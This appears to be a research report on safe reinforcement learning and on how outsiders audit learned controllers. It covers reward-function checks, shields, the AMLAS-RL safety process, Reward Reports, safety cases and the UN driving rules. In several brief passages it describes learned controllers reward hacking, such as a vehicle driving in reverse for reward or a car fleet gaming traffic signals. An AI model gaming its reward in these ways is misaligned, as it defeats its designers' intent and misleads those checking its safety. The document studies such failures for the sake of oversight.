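| Requirement on the pump | Policy A: 1 m³ every night | Policy B: 900 m³ on one night in 1,000 |
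|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 m³ per night | Met (1.0) | Met (0.9) |
| At most a 1% chance per night of spilling over 10 m³ | Met (0%) | Met (0.1%) |
| At most a 0.01% chance per night of spilling over 10 m³ | Met (0%) | Broken (0.1%) |
| At most 0.1 m³ in any five-minute step | Met (about 0.01) | Broken (15) |

The limit on probability rules out policy B only if somebody sets the permitted chance low enough. It also counts spilling 11 cubic metres and spilling 900 as the same failure. A limit "at every step" can still allow policy B if it applies to the *expected* cost at each step, as one form in the survey by Wachi and colleagues does. Averaged over all nights, policy B spills 0.015 cubic metres per step at two in the morning, so it would pass a limit of 0.1.

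Developers have reasons not to choose the strictest form every time. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with certainty usually lowers the reward, and where demand and weather vary widely, there may be no useful policy that satisfies the requirement. Limits on probability are also hard to train for directly, so most researchers approximate them, for example by limiting the expected number of steps in an unsafe state. This approximation is cautious because the expected number of steps is never smaller than the chance of entering an unsafe state. Policy B has a 0.1 percent chance of overflowing on a given night, but because the flood lasts 60 steps, its expected number of overflow steps is 0.06, which is 60 times larger.

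The available software may also influence the choice. According to Wachi and colleagues, the algorithms in widely used open-source packages mostly handle average limits or limits on the total cost of each run. For several of the best-known algorithms, their survey lists no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training. If a developer tells an authority that it trained the controller "with a safety constraint", the authority knows what the training aimed for but still needs to ask how often the finished policy breaks the limit.

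### Shields

A shield is a separate mechanism that checks an action before it takes effect and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The float switch on the pump is a crude version. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) describes shields that contain a model of the environment and a formal statement of the constraints. Engineers can use them during training to narrow the learner's choice of actions, or after release to override bad ones.

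Suppose the pump raises the level by two percentage points every five minutes. To keep the tank at or below 88 percent, a shield could refuse the command "pump on" whenever the level is above 86. But the valve sticks, so water may keep flowing for 15 minutes after the controller switches the pump off. A shield whose designer didn't know this would allow the pump to start at 86 and let the tank reach 94. A shield built with the right model of the valve would refuse the command above 80.

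A shield appeals to outsiders because it can be short and readable. An inspector can test the rule about 80 percent without understanding the neural network, and the developer can retrain the policy without changing the shield. Ashton also values keeping the constraint separate from the learning method.

Jansen and colleagues identified three difficulties with shields in 2020. Formal checking takes a lot of computation. A shield may also prevent the learner from exploring, which leaves it with a worse policy. And when outcomes depend on chance, few actions are simply safe or unsafe, so somebody has to choose a threshold for acceptable risk. A shield also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. Switching off a pump prevents an overflow, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist may be hit by the lorry behind it.

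### How many crashes does a reward function tolerate?

A developer who relies on penalties should at least know what those penalties permit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten in depth, and wrote to their authors for missing details. They developed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while the last four give only warnings.

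| Question to ask of the reward function | What Knox and colleagues found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers did, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a trip ending in a crash above staying parked |
| How much crash risk does it accept? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
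| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one racing car clung to the track's centre because the reward encouraged it |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Example: a car rewarded only for progress may brake and accelerate harshly |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it until the policy looked good? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
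| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did |

The failures in the second row come from simple arithmetic. The reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gave one point for each metre of progress and almost nothing for collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculate that a car that drives 500 metres and then crashes scores 501, while a parked car scores 0. (One of the seven papers was about a video game, where crashing matters less.)

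To find the crash risk that a reward function accepts, they compare three trips: a successful one, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one where the car never leaves its parking place. They then look for the success rate $p$ at which the reward function gives driving and staying parked the same score:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. One of their cases comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so a success earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. A car that stays parked until the 20-second limit earns $-1$. The equation becomes:

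$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

The reward function therefore scores driving above staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. The crossing is 20 metres long, so that rate equals one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scored higher than staying parked at up to about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager. The collision penalty in Isele and colleagues' function would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to bring the threshold down to even the teenager's crash rate.

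Designers can defend a low crash penalty on the grounds that a car that loses 180,000 points for each crash may learn early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that the training method should solve it. A developer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Keeping the penalty low throughout leaves the finished controller with the wrong objective.

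The calculation also depends on assumptions, such as the time limit, that nobody made with safety in mind. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. With that limit, the parked car earns −3, and the tolerated crash rate more than doubles, to about one trip in three. A policy may also crash less often than its reward function permits. The method is still useful because it turns a list of weights into a figure that a road authority can compare with its own.

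Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers would not have to invent exchange rates between comfort, time and injury. Some prices already exist: the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at \$11.6 million in 2020. A developer who used that figure would at least be using a price that a public body had set.

People still check reward functions largely by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions in driving, apart from these eight checks. It describes manually checking whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes software that generates critical traffic situations as a first step towards automating the checks.

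### Six stages for a delivery vehicle

Even a well-chosen reward function is only one step between the requirement and the finished controller. Someone has to write the requirement first, and someone other than the reward's designer should check the result. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a six-stage process for machine learning in general. Its users build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, alongside the system. If one stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

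*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) adapts the process to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight "unsafe zones", where something such as radiation might damage the goods.

The first stage belongs to whoever is responsible for the safety of the whole system. Imrie and colleagues don't assign it to a named team, but it draws on people who know the operating domain and on a HAZOP study, a structured search for ways in which a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. For the vehicle, this produces three requirements:

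- It reaches the destination before its energy runs out on at least 60 percent of missions. It starts with 250 units and uses one per step.
- It spends no more than 20 steps of a mission in unsafe zones, because longer exposure could put the goods at substantial risk.
- It hits the obstacle on no more than 10 percent of missions, partly because workers who retrieve a damaged vehicle are exposed to danger.

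The second stage translates the requirements into a form engineers can build from. For a system that detects objects in images, this could mean turning a safety goal into permitted rates of false alarms and missed objects. Imrie and colleagues decide that the vehicle's requirements need no translation, because the learned controller has complete control of the vehicle. But they warn the engineers that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones conflict with the aim of reaching the destination.

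The third stage differs most from the original method. It produces plans instead of datasets because a learned controller generates its own data. The development team works from a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent verification team writes its own plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the system. This makes it harder to tune a policy to the test. The verification team may still work for the same company as the developers, so it is not necessarily an auditor.

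The developers write the reward function and train the policy only at the fourth stage. Their vehicle earns points for getting closer to the destination and is meant to lose 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects, the vehicle appears to meet all three requirements, and the developers hand it over.

The verification team handles the fifth stage. It runs 500 random trials and 250 targeted ones in which the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It uses another 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities in a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. A program called a model checker then analyses that model.

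| | Required | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot satisfy the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The vehicle therefore never reaches the sixth stage, where the team would install the policy in the complete delivery system and test whole missions. The team would log the sequences of events that led to failures and, if necessary, add a shield. It would also check for reward hacking. For example, the vehicle might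 learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could earn a high reward but be unsuitable for carrying the goods.

### How much do the vehicle's test results prove?

The separate team found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, which is a good argument for having such a team. The numbers are less conclusive than they look in the table.

The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averages. An average of 15.94 steps could mean that every mission stayed below 20, or that 759 of the 1,000 missions spent 21 steps in a zone and the others never entered one. To tell, the developers would need to count the missions that exceeded 20 steps, but the internal test plan called only for averages. The targeted result, an average of 23.48, does prove that at least some missions broke the limit.

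The completion rate is too close to its 60 percent threshold for 1,000 trials to show whether the vehicle meets it. With 602 successes, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 63 percent, so the true rate could easily be below 60. If the true rate were 60.2 percent, the developers would need about 230,000 trials before the interval excluded 60. The interval for the 250 targeted trials runs from about 51 to 64 percent, so those trials alone don't establish that the vehicle completes fewer than 60 percent of missions near the obstacle. The evidence on collisions is better, since the interval for the developers' tests stays below 10 percent.

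It is also unclear which missions the 60 percent refers to. If one mission in twenty starts close to the obstacle, a rate of 57.6 percent in those missions barely changes the overall rate, and a vehicle that completes 60.8 percent of random missions could still comply. Imrie and colleagues apply the requirement near the obstacle as well, which is a reasonable reading for safety but not the only one their wording allows.

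A more basic problem arises in the second stage. The policy's 48 inputs are all readings from range sensors, which detect the destination, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. None of them measures the remaining energy or the number of steps already spent in unsafe zones, although two of the three requirements depend on those quantities. Wachi and colleagues show how to handle a limit on total cost by having the controller track the unused allowance, which turns the total into a limit at each step. After 18 steps in unsafe zones, for example, the remaining allowance would be two steps. So the requirements did need translating, at least into a list of what the policy must observe.

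The reward function contains no term for energy either. Ignoring discounting, the points for progress add up to the distance gained, so a vehicle that stops just short of the destination earns almost as much as one that arrives. Knox and colleagues describe the same flaw in a reward for progress along a route, which gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The developers' results imply that about 32 percent of missions ended without an arrival or a collision, which under the test plan means the vehicle ran out of energy. Imrie and colleagues don't analyse those missions, so the reward is only a possible explanation.

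They present the vehicle as an illustration of the process, and a failure is useful in that illustration because it shows why the process needs a verification team. They plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot.

Imrie and colleagues report that Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite order, writing a complete safety case for an existing learned component on the QCar, a small experimental vehicle made by Quanser. Sivakumar's team adapted AMLAS and a related framework, SMIRK, used three of the six AMLAS stages, and concentrated on hazard analysis, safety requirements and validation of the deployed component. A retrospective case is often all that a deployer can get for a product it has already bought. But people who write requirements after seeing a policy's behaviour may be tempted to set thresholds it already meets, and readers of the case need dated records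 to rule that out.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Two formulas in the AMLAS-RL paper contradict the text around them. The first defines the reward as progress minus cost, $R_t = r_t - c_t$, but the paper gives the cost as −10 for a collision and −0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone. Subtracting a negative cost raises the reward, so the formula as printed gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle.

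The other error is in the properties for the model checker. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as arrival at the destination. Read literally, its properties therefore require the vehicle to crash with a probability of at least 60 percent and to arrive with a probability of at most 10 percent.

There is no reason to think the team's code contains either error. A vehicle that earned 10 points per collision would probably collide far more often than this one did, and the model checker's results agree with the ordinary tests. Such small slips are common in technical writing. For example, an appendix by Knox and colleagues gives the total reward for one crash as −515.71, but the tolerated crash rate they derive from it requires about −2,342.

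Such slips are a serious problem, however, for an auditor who receives only documents, because she can see that a formula is wrong but can't tell whether the mistake is in the report or in the system. The reverse case is worse, because the formula in the report could be correct while the code has the wrong sign, and she couldn't discover this by reading the report. The developer could easily help by running a recorded collision through the reward function used in training and giving her the score to check against the formula.

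### Requirements without a formula

All of these methods assume that somebody can write the cost down. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes instead that people can recognise an unsafe run but can't say in advance what makes it unsafe. It needs only a collection of runs, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. A model learns to give every step a score between 0 and 1, and multiplying the scores gives the estimated probability that the run is safe. If three steps score 1, 0.95 and 0.4, the run has an estimated 38 percent chance of being safe, mostly because of the last step. A training algorithm can then use the scores in place of a written cost.

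Low and Kumar report that their method performs nearly as well as one given the true constraint. But in their experiments, a script labelled the runs by applying a known rule. Real labellers would disagree, and a utility manager might call a night safe when the people living below the tank would not. Whoever chooses the labellers therefore influences the requirement. The method also requires a minimum share of safe runs, which Low and Kumar set at 90 percent because requiring 100 percent would make the policy highly conservative. If each run were one night at the pump, 90 percent would allow 36 unsafe nights a year.

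Learning from examples makes most sense where no written rule exists. The law does have written rules, but Ashton argues that many of them don't fit the constraints that researchers normally use. He wrote about laws that apply to people, or to automated systems in general, and not specifically to learned controllers. A speed limit is the easy case, because it restricts a measurable state and a simple formula can express it. Other laws require more:

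- Careless driving is an offence of conduct, so judging it may require a sequence of actions and not just the car's present speed and position.
- Britain's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets. Markets can become disorderly without any help from the algorithm, so the rule depends on what caused the disorder.
- Attempted crimes need not cause the harm they aim at, so judging them involves outcomes that were likely but never happened.
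- American law against "spoofing" prohibits placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The same orders and cancellations may be legal or illegal depending on their purpose.

Ashton divides the problem into three tasks. Someone must encode the law in a form that a machine can interpret, build a mechanism that determines whether behaviour breaks it, and restrict the policy to behaviour that doesn't. For the encoding, he points to temporal logics, which are formal languages with terms such as "always" and "until", and notes that other researchers have used one to encode rules for road junctions. The policy also needs a record of past states and actions, since the present state alone may not show whether the next action would complete a forbidden sequence. Many laws would also require a model that predicts an action's effects. Someone must also decide which law takes priority when two conflict.

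Intent is the hardest element. Ashton knew of no formal language that could express it. In his definition, an agent directly intends a state if its action causes that state and the agent desires it. He suggests treating a learned controller's estimates of how much reward different states will bring as evidence of what it desires. Judging intent this way requires the reward function or the policy's internal values, which an outsider who sees only the trades doesn't have. Many learned controllers also don't explicitly predict the results of their actions, so it is unclear how a court would apply a test of what the controller foresaw.

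A developer of a trading system might avoid the problem by substituting a measurable rule, for example that the controller may cancel no more than 90 percent of its orders. An honest trader who updates prices every few seconds could break that rule, while a spoofer could stay within it by letting a few small orders go through. The rule can also go out of date. Ashton, who says he is a computer scientist and not a legal practitioner, observes that courts change the meaning of concepts such as causation and intent through precedent. If a court widened the definition of spoofing, the developer would have to revise the constraint, and probably retrain the policy, before the controller could trade lawfully again.

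## What must developers write down so that outsiders can check it?

Before a utility switches on the pump controller, the controller's developer chooses a penalty for spills, a planning horizon and a simulator that may or may not model a sticking valve. Outsiders cannot determine these choices from the finished network, so they can check them only if somebody wrote them down. The two main proposals for what to write are the Reward Report, a record of what a system optimises and why, and the safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe.

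### The six parts of a Reward Report

Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report in a white paper in February 2022. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) then turned the idea into a six-part template. The entries for the pump are invented.

| Part | What the designer records | Possible entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward function is in use, whom to contact | Town water utility, from 1 March; the duty engineer's number |
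| Optimisation intent | The goal, the reasons for using learning, the measures in the reward, the measures that staff only monitor, known reward hacking | Cheaper pumping; staff monitor pressure in top-floor flats, but the reward leaves it out |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, how they can contest its decisions | Replaces the night operator; neighbours can phone for a shutdown |
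| Implementation | How the designer weighted the reward, what the system observes, how often it retrains | €100 per spill, based on past insurance claims |
| Evaluation | The test environment, the results, how far they apply to real use, the standards to meet | 10,000 simulated nights, none with frost |
| System maintenance | The date of the next review, events that force an earlier one, a log of changes | Yearly, or after any level above 88 percent |

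Maintenance is the main difference from earlier formats. Gilbert and colleagues say an early review should be forced by events such as a group of stakeholders using an agreed power to demand an audit, or a metric crossing a safety threshold. After each review, the designer adds to the change log what changed, when and why. At the pump, one entry might record that the utility raised the spill penalty from €50 to €100 after a flood in January. A neighbour could see from this entry that the utility had previously set a lower penalty for flooding her cellar. An engineer who joins five years later would know why the penalty is so high before trying to lower it.

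The template keeps little of the white paper's call for a record of rejected designs. Designers must explain why they preferred learning to a hand-written policy, say whether anyone tried other algorithms and, "if applicable", compare the behaviour that other specifications produce. No field covers rejected reward functions. A developer who tried penalties of €20, €50 and €80 before settling on €100 could complete the form without mentioning the earlier trials, although they would show an authority how the number of spills depends on the penalty. Such tuning was common in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, so many developers probably have trials to report.

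Model cards and datasheets are older formats. A model card describes a trained model, including its recommended uses, main performance figures and known ethical problems. A datasheet explains why someone collected a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. For the pump, a datasheet would cover the records of water demand and a model card would cover the trained network, but neither has an obvious place for the €100 or the reason behind it.

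Gilbert and colleagues also point out that engineers can reuse a model card for different applications, whereas a Reward Report belongs to a single deployment. A controller sold to 30 towns would need 30 reports, because each tank has different neighbours. They argue that issuing a new model card at every update would not be enough, because it would not record what the designers expected of the learning method or what evidence would change their minds. A company could add those questions to its model cards, since the questions matter more than the name of the form.

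### Three kinds of feedback and three branches of law

A Reward Report is meant to track three kinds of feedback. The white paper matches each one to a branch of law.

| Feedback | Example at the pump | Branch of law | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: observations lead to actions | The pump goes on when the tank is low | Antitrust | A firm that controls a whole domain, such as a city's traffic, could shut out rivals |
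| Behavioural: data change the policy | The utility retrains the controller on last winter's records | Liability | The policy may learn harmful behaviour that the designer could have foreseen |
| Exogenous: the world outside the specification changes in response | A laundry moves its washing to the hours when pressure is high | Administrative law | A public domain may drift in ways that no statute or specification anticipated |

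The matches are analogies, and they don't work as a way of sorting cases. A pump with a fixed policy has only control feedback between observations and actions, but if it floods a cellar, the cellar's owner will sue for damages, not under antitrust law. Market power comes from a firm's size and position, so a company that timed every traffic light in a city by hand would have as much of it as one that used a learned controller.

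Behavioural feedback can create an antitrust problem. Suppose two petrol stations retrain their pricing controllers every week. Each controller may learn that price cuts don't pay, because the other station always matches them, and both may settle on high prices. A competition authority would want to investigate this even if nobody was hurt and neither owner intended it.

The white paper also applies its own categories inconsistently. One of its examples of a liability claim concerns a neighbourhood where house prices fall because of how a fleet of automated cars behaves. But house prices lie outside the fleet's specification, so by the paper's definition this is exogenous feedback.

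Administrative law is also limited because it mainly governs public bodies. Gilbert and colleagues cite a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that US courts should treat some private AI systems as state actors, with the same duty as government to respect constitutional rights. A court would ask whether the system performs a function that traditionally belongs to government, whether the state pushed for its use, and whether public and private roles are entangled. A company that runs a city's traffic lights might meet these tests, but a news recommender that leads editors to write clickbait probably would not, even though its exogenous effects could be larger.

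The later paper keeps the three kinds of feedback but links each to a part of the specification instead of to its legal match. This is more useful, because an investigator can work out which records to request. For control feedback, she needs the log of observations and actions; for behavioural feedback, the successive rewards and training data; and for exogenous feedback, facts about the town that the controller never received.

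The white paper's argument about liability is still useful without the matching. Negligence usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to show when nobody can explain a policy's behaviour. A dated report that lists the risk makes foreseeability much easier to show. In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of automated cars learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. If the designers had documented that risk, the neighbours' complaint is partly against the city's planners if they approved the fleet anyway, or against the fleet's managers if they hid the document.

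### A worked report on a chatbot

The paper contains four example reports, on a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Gilbert's team wrote the BlenderBot report with help from Meta, so it is closer to an outside reconstruction than to a developer's own disclosure. The team included the chatbot, although Meta did not market it as a reinforcement learning system, because Meta planned to retrain it on feedback from users, who could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down.

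Some of the entries would help an outsider. Users could contest what the chatbot did only by voting a message down and giving a reason. If a filter flagged a message as unsafe, the chatbot sent a canned reply. In tests before release, crowdworkers judged the new version knowledgeable roughly 46 percent of the time, compared with 15 and 23 percent for its two predecessors.

Other entries are vague or missing. The fields on measurement and on engineering tricks are blank. The report gives no timetable for retraining and leaves open how Meta would weigh users' votes against the labels it had paid for. It lists the votes as a performance metric but describes the reward only as "based on minimizing safety risk", with no formula. Nobody could use that entry to repeat Knox and colleagues' calculation of how much harm a reward tolerates. As of September 2022, some measures of success were still undecided.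 A regulator who sees a blank field knows what to ask Meta for, but a diligent team with the company's cooperation still could not determine what the system optimised.

Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository and invited others to contribute Reward Reports, but uptake appears to have been low. No large developer seems to publish them routinely, and regulators of physical systems have turned to safety cases instead.

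### Claim, argument and evidence

A Reward Report does not include a judgment about whether the system is safe. A developer could accurately fill in every field for a controller that floods the street once a month. The white paper presents the format as a way to make a safety review possible, but someone else still has to carry out the review. In a safety case, the developer starts by claiming that the system is safe, then presents evidence and the argument connecting it to the claim.

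For the pump, the claim might be that the tank spills on no more than one night in 10,000. The developer's tests show that the controller tries to overfill the tank on one night in 100, and that the float switch fails to stop the pump one time in 1,000. The argument is that a spill requires both failures, so its probability is:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is ten times better than the claim requires, but the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the developer ran the tests in summer. In winter, ice jams the float on one night in 500. Because the valve also sticks in frost, the controller overfills the tank on one in ten of those nights. Frost alone then causes a spill on one night in 5,000, so the claim is false even though every test result was correct, because the argument wrongly assumed that the failures were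 independent.

Laying out the case this way lets critics challenge one piece at a time. An auditor can repeat the float test. A technician who has never seen the neural network can point out that frost affects both parts. The neighbours can object to the claim because it treats a puddle and a flooded street alike. In the AMLAS-RL process, a separate verification team does some of this checking before release. A deployer can do it before buying and a regulator before approving, and a court may have to do it after an accident.

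Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez offer practitioners a checklist that covers algorithm design, the training environment and ethical considerations. It is quicker to use than a safety case and may catch omissions early, while they are easy to fix. But a completed checklist is weak evidence for an outsider. A developer could truthfully tick a box to confirm that it had considered differences between the simulator and the site, yet still have decided that frost didn't matter. To challenge that decision, a regulator needs the reasoning, which belongs in a safety case, or at least in the evaluation part of a Reward Report.

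### The UN rules on automated driving

Vehicle regulators are about to rely on safety cases on a large scale. New UN rules cover vehicles that can perform the whole driving task within a stated operating domain. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the least automated cars covered are those that let drivers look away on a motorway but require them to take over when asked. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of whether its maker used reinforcement learning.

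On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved identical requirements for self-driving cars under two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

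The June vote did not bring the 1958 version, draft Regulation No. 185, into force. UN News (2026) expected that to happen in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Blocking the regulation would take objections from more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13. Otherwise the regulation, which does not yet bind any manufacturer, will take effect on adoption at the end of January 2027.

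The regulation requires two main kinds of document, each with its own check. The first describes the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find and handle risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors examine whether those procedures exist and work. They might ask who has the power to stop a release, or how news of a near miss reaches the engineers who retrain the policy.

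The second document is the safety case for the vehicle, which must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The manufacturer must also describe the operating domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting among the conditions to describe. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to refine its list of hazards.

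Neither check can replace the other, because a company with excellent procedures can still build a car that misjudges cyclists, and a careless company may happen to build a safe one. The audit is especially useful for controllers that developers keep retraining, because an authority that cannot study every version in depth can at least check how the company decides which versions to release.

The European Union took a similar view in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. The drafters thought the systems too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so they also asked for documentation. The UN drafters have gone further. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the new texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. That makes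 sense for a learned controller, since a developer could train the policy on any published test course until it passed. But it also means the assessment depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the documentation.

Usually, a single national authority will judge the manufacturer's file. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether countries that merely accept another country's approval must also have the competence that the regulation demands of approval authorities. The United Kingdom's representative replied that only the authority that grants the approval must have it. A manufacturer could therefore take its file to the authority it expects to be most lenient, then sell the car in countries whose experts have never read the file. Those countries may act against vehicles that turn out not to comply, but by then the vehicles are on their roads.

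Guidance could narrow the differences between authorities, but the wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* makes the examples neither definitive nor compulsory and has authorities assess each safety case on its own merits. That leaves room for unusual designs, but two competent authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed on 2 October 2026 to harmonise the audit provisions and add a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This was almost four months before the audit rules could take effect.

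Another amendment, proposed on 10 June and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This matters for reinforcement learning because if a developer trains and tests a policy in the same simulator, an error in the simulator affects both the policy and the evidence for it. For example, a car trained on simulated roads that are never slippery will brake too late in the wet, and tests in that simulator will not reveal the problem. A reviewer could use the documented limitations to decide which tests to repeat on a real track.

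Countries outside the 1958 agreement will use the documents differently. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves a safety case before sale. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is consulting from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 on updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management systems among the possible chapters. China has told the drafting group that its national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

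### Can outsiders trust what developers write?

Developers produce all these documents, and they have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. They choose the claims, run most of the tests and decide which failures to mention, so a safety case can easily become a search for evidence that supports a decision already made.

A completed safety case can still miss a fatal hazard, as happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft with no learned controller. Its safety case was finished in 2005. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about thirty years, and that careful work would have identified the fire risk. He also criticised the independent adviser that had endorsed the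 safety case.

Developers who honestly record the designs they rejected may also be creating evidence against themselves. In American product liability law, a person who claims that a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Suppose the pump's developer tried a penalty of €200, saw the spills almost disappear, and went back to €100 because the controller saved more electricity at that setting. A record of that trial might be the best evidence the neighbours could get. Gilbert and colleagues want reports to include such trials, and call these reports "design receipts". But a company lawyer would probably advise leaving the trial out, and under a voluntary scheme the company has little reason to reject that advice. Records of rejected designs are therefore likely to contain little unless an authority can refuse approval without them, or a court can hold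 their absence against the developer.

The main reply to the objection is that a written claim lets outsiders show that its author was wrong. Suppose the utility has claimed that the tank will spill on at most one night in 10,000, and it spills on two nights in the first year. If the claim were true and the nights were independent, the chance of two or more spills in 365 nights would be about one in 1,500. The neighbours can make this argument in court with a calendar and some photographs, without seeing the reward function or the network. The utility might answer that both spills came in the same frosty week, so the nights were not independent, but it would then admit that its safety case overlooked frost. If the utility had written only that the controller was "safe and thoroughly tested", two spills would be much weaker evidence against its claim.

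This reply is strong for claims about visible events that include a number and a stated operating domain. It is weaker for claims about rare disasters, because a false claim of one death in ten million hours can stand for years before anyone has enough data to refute it. It is weakest for claims about the developer's own conduct, such as that nobody found a safer design, because the only evidence against them may be in training logs and emails that the developer never meant outsiders to read.

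## How much access does an auditor need?

Training logs and old emails can contradict a developer's account of its own conduct, but only if someone outside the company is allowed to read them. An auditor checking the pump controller might only be able to send it readings and see whether it returns "on" or "off". She might also get the developer's simulator, its files or the neural network itself. Developers have reason to withhold these because they are what a competitor would most like to copy.

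### What each kind of access reveals about the pump

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs and study the system's outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as code, training data and internal test results.

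Writers also use the term "grey-box" access, but with different meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to the network's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has the logs and settings of a deployed system but can't see inside the model. A company that runs somebody else's product typically has this second kind of access, as the water utility would. An outside regulator called in after an accident typically has only black-box access, unless the developer cooperates.

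These definitions suit systems that answer one question at a time. A flood can build up over many decisions that each look harmless, so an auditor of the pump policy also has to run the policy in a simulator for whole nights. With the developer's simulator, she can check the reported results. If she builds her own, she can also test for hazards the developer left out, such as the sticking valve.

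| Access | Safety question it can answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the policy | Does it switch the pump on above 86 percent in the situations she tries? | Every situation she doesn't try |
| Running it in the developer's simulator | Can she reproduce the reported spill rate? Do harmless-looking actions add up to a flood? | Whether the simulator matches the real tank |
| Reading the reward function and training logs | How did the developer price a spill? Did it see frost, or reject a safer version? | How the finished policy behaves |
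| Inspecting the network | Can the policy switch the pump on above 86 percent anywhere in a stated range of conditions? | Whether the range and the model of the tank are right |

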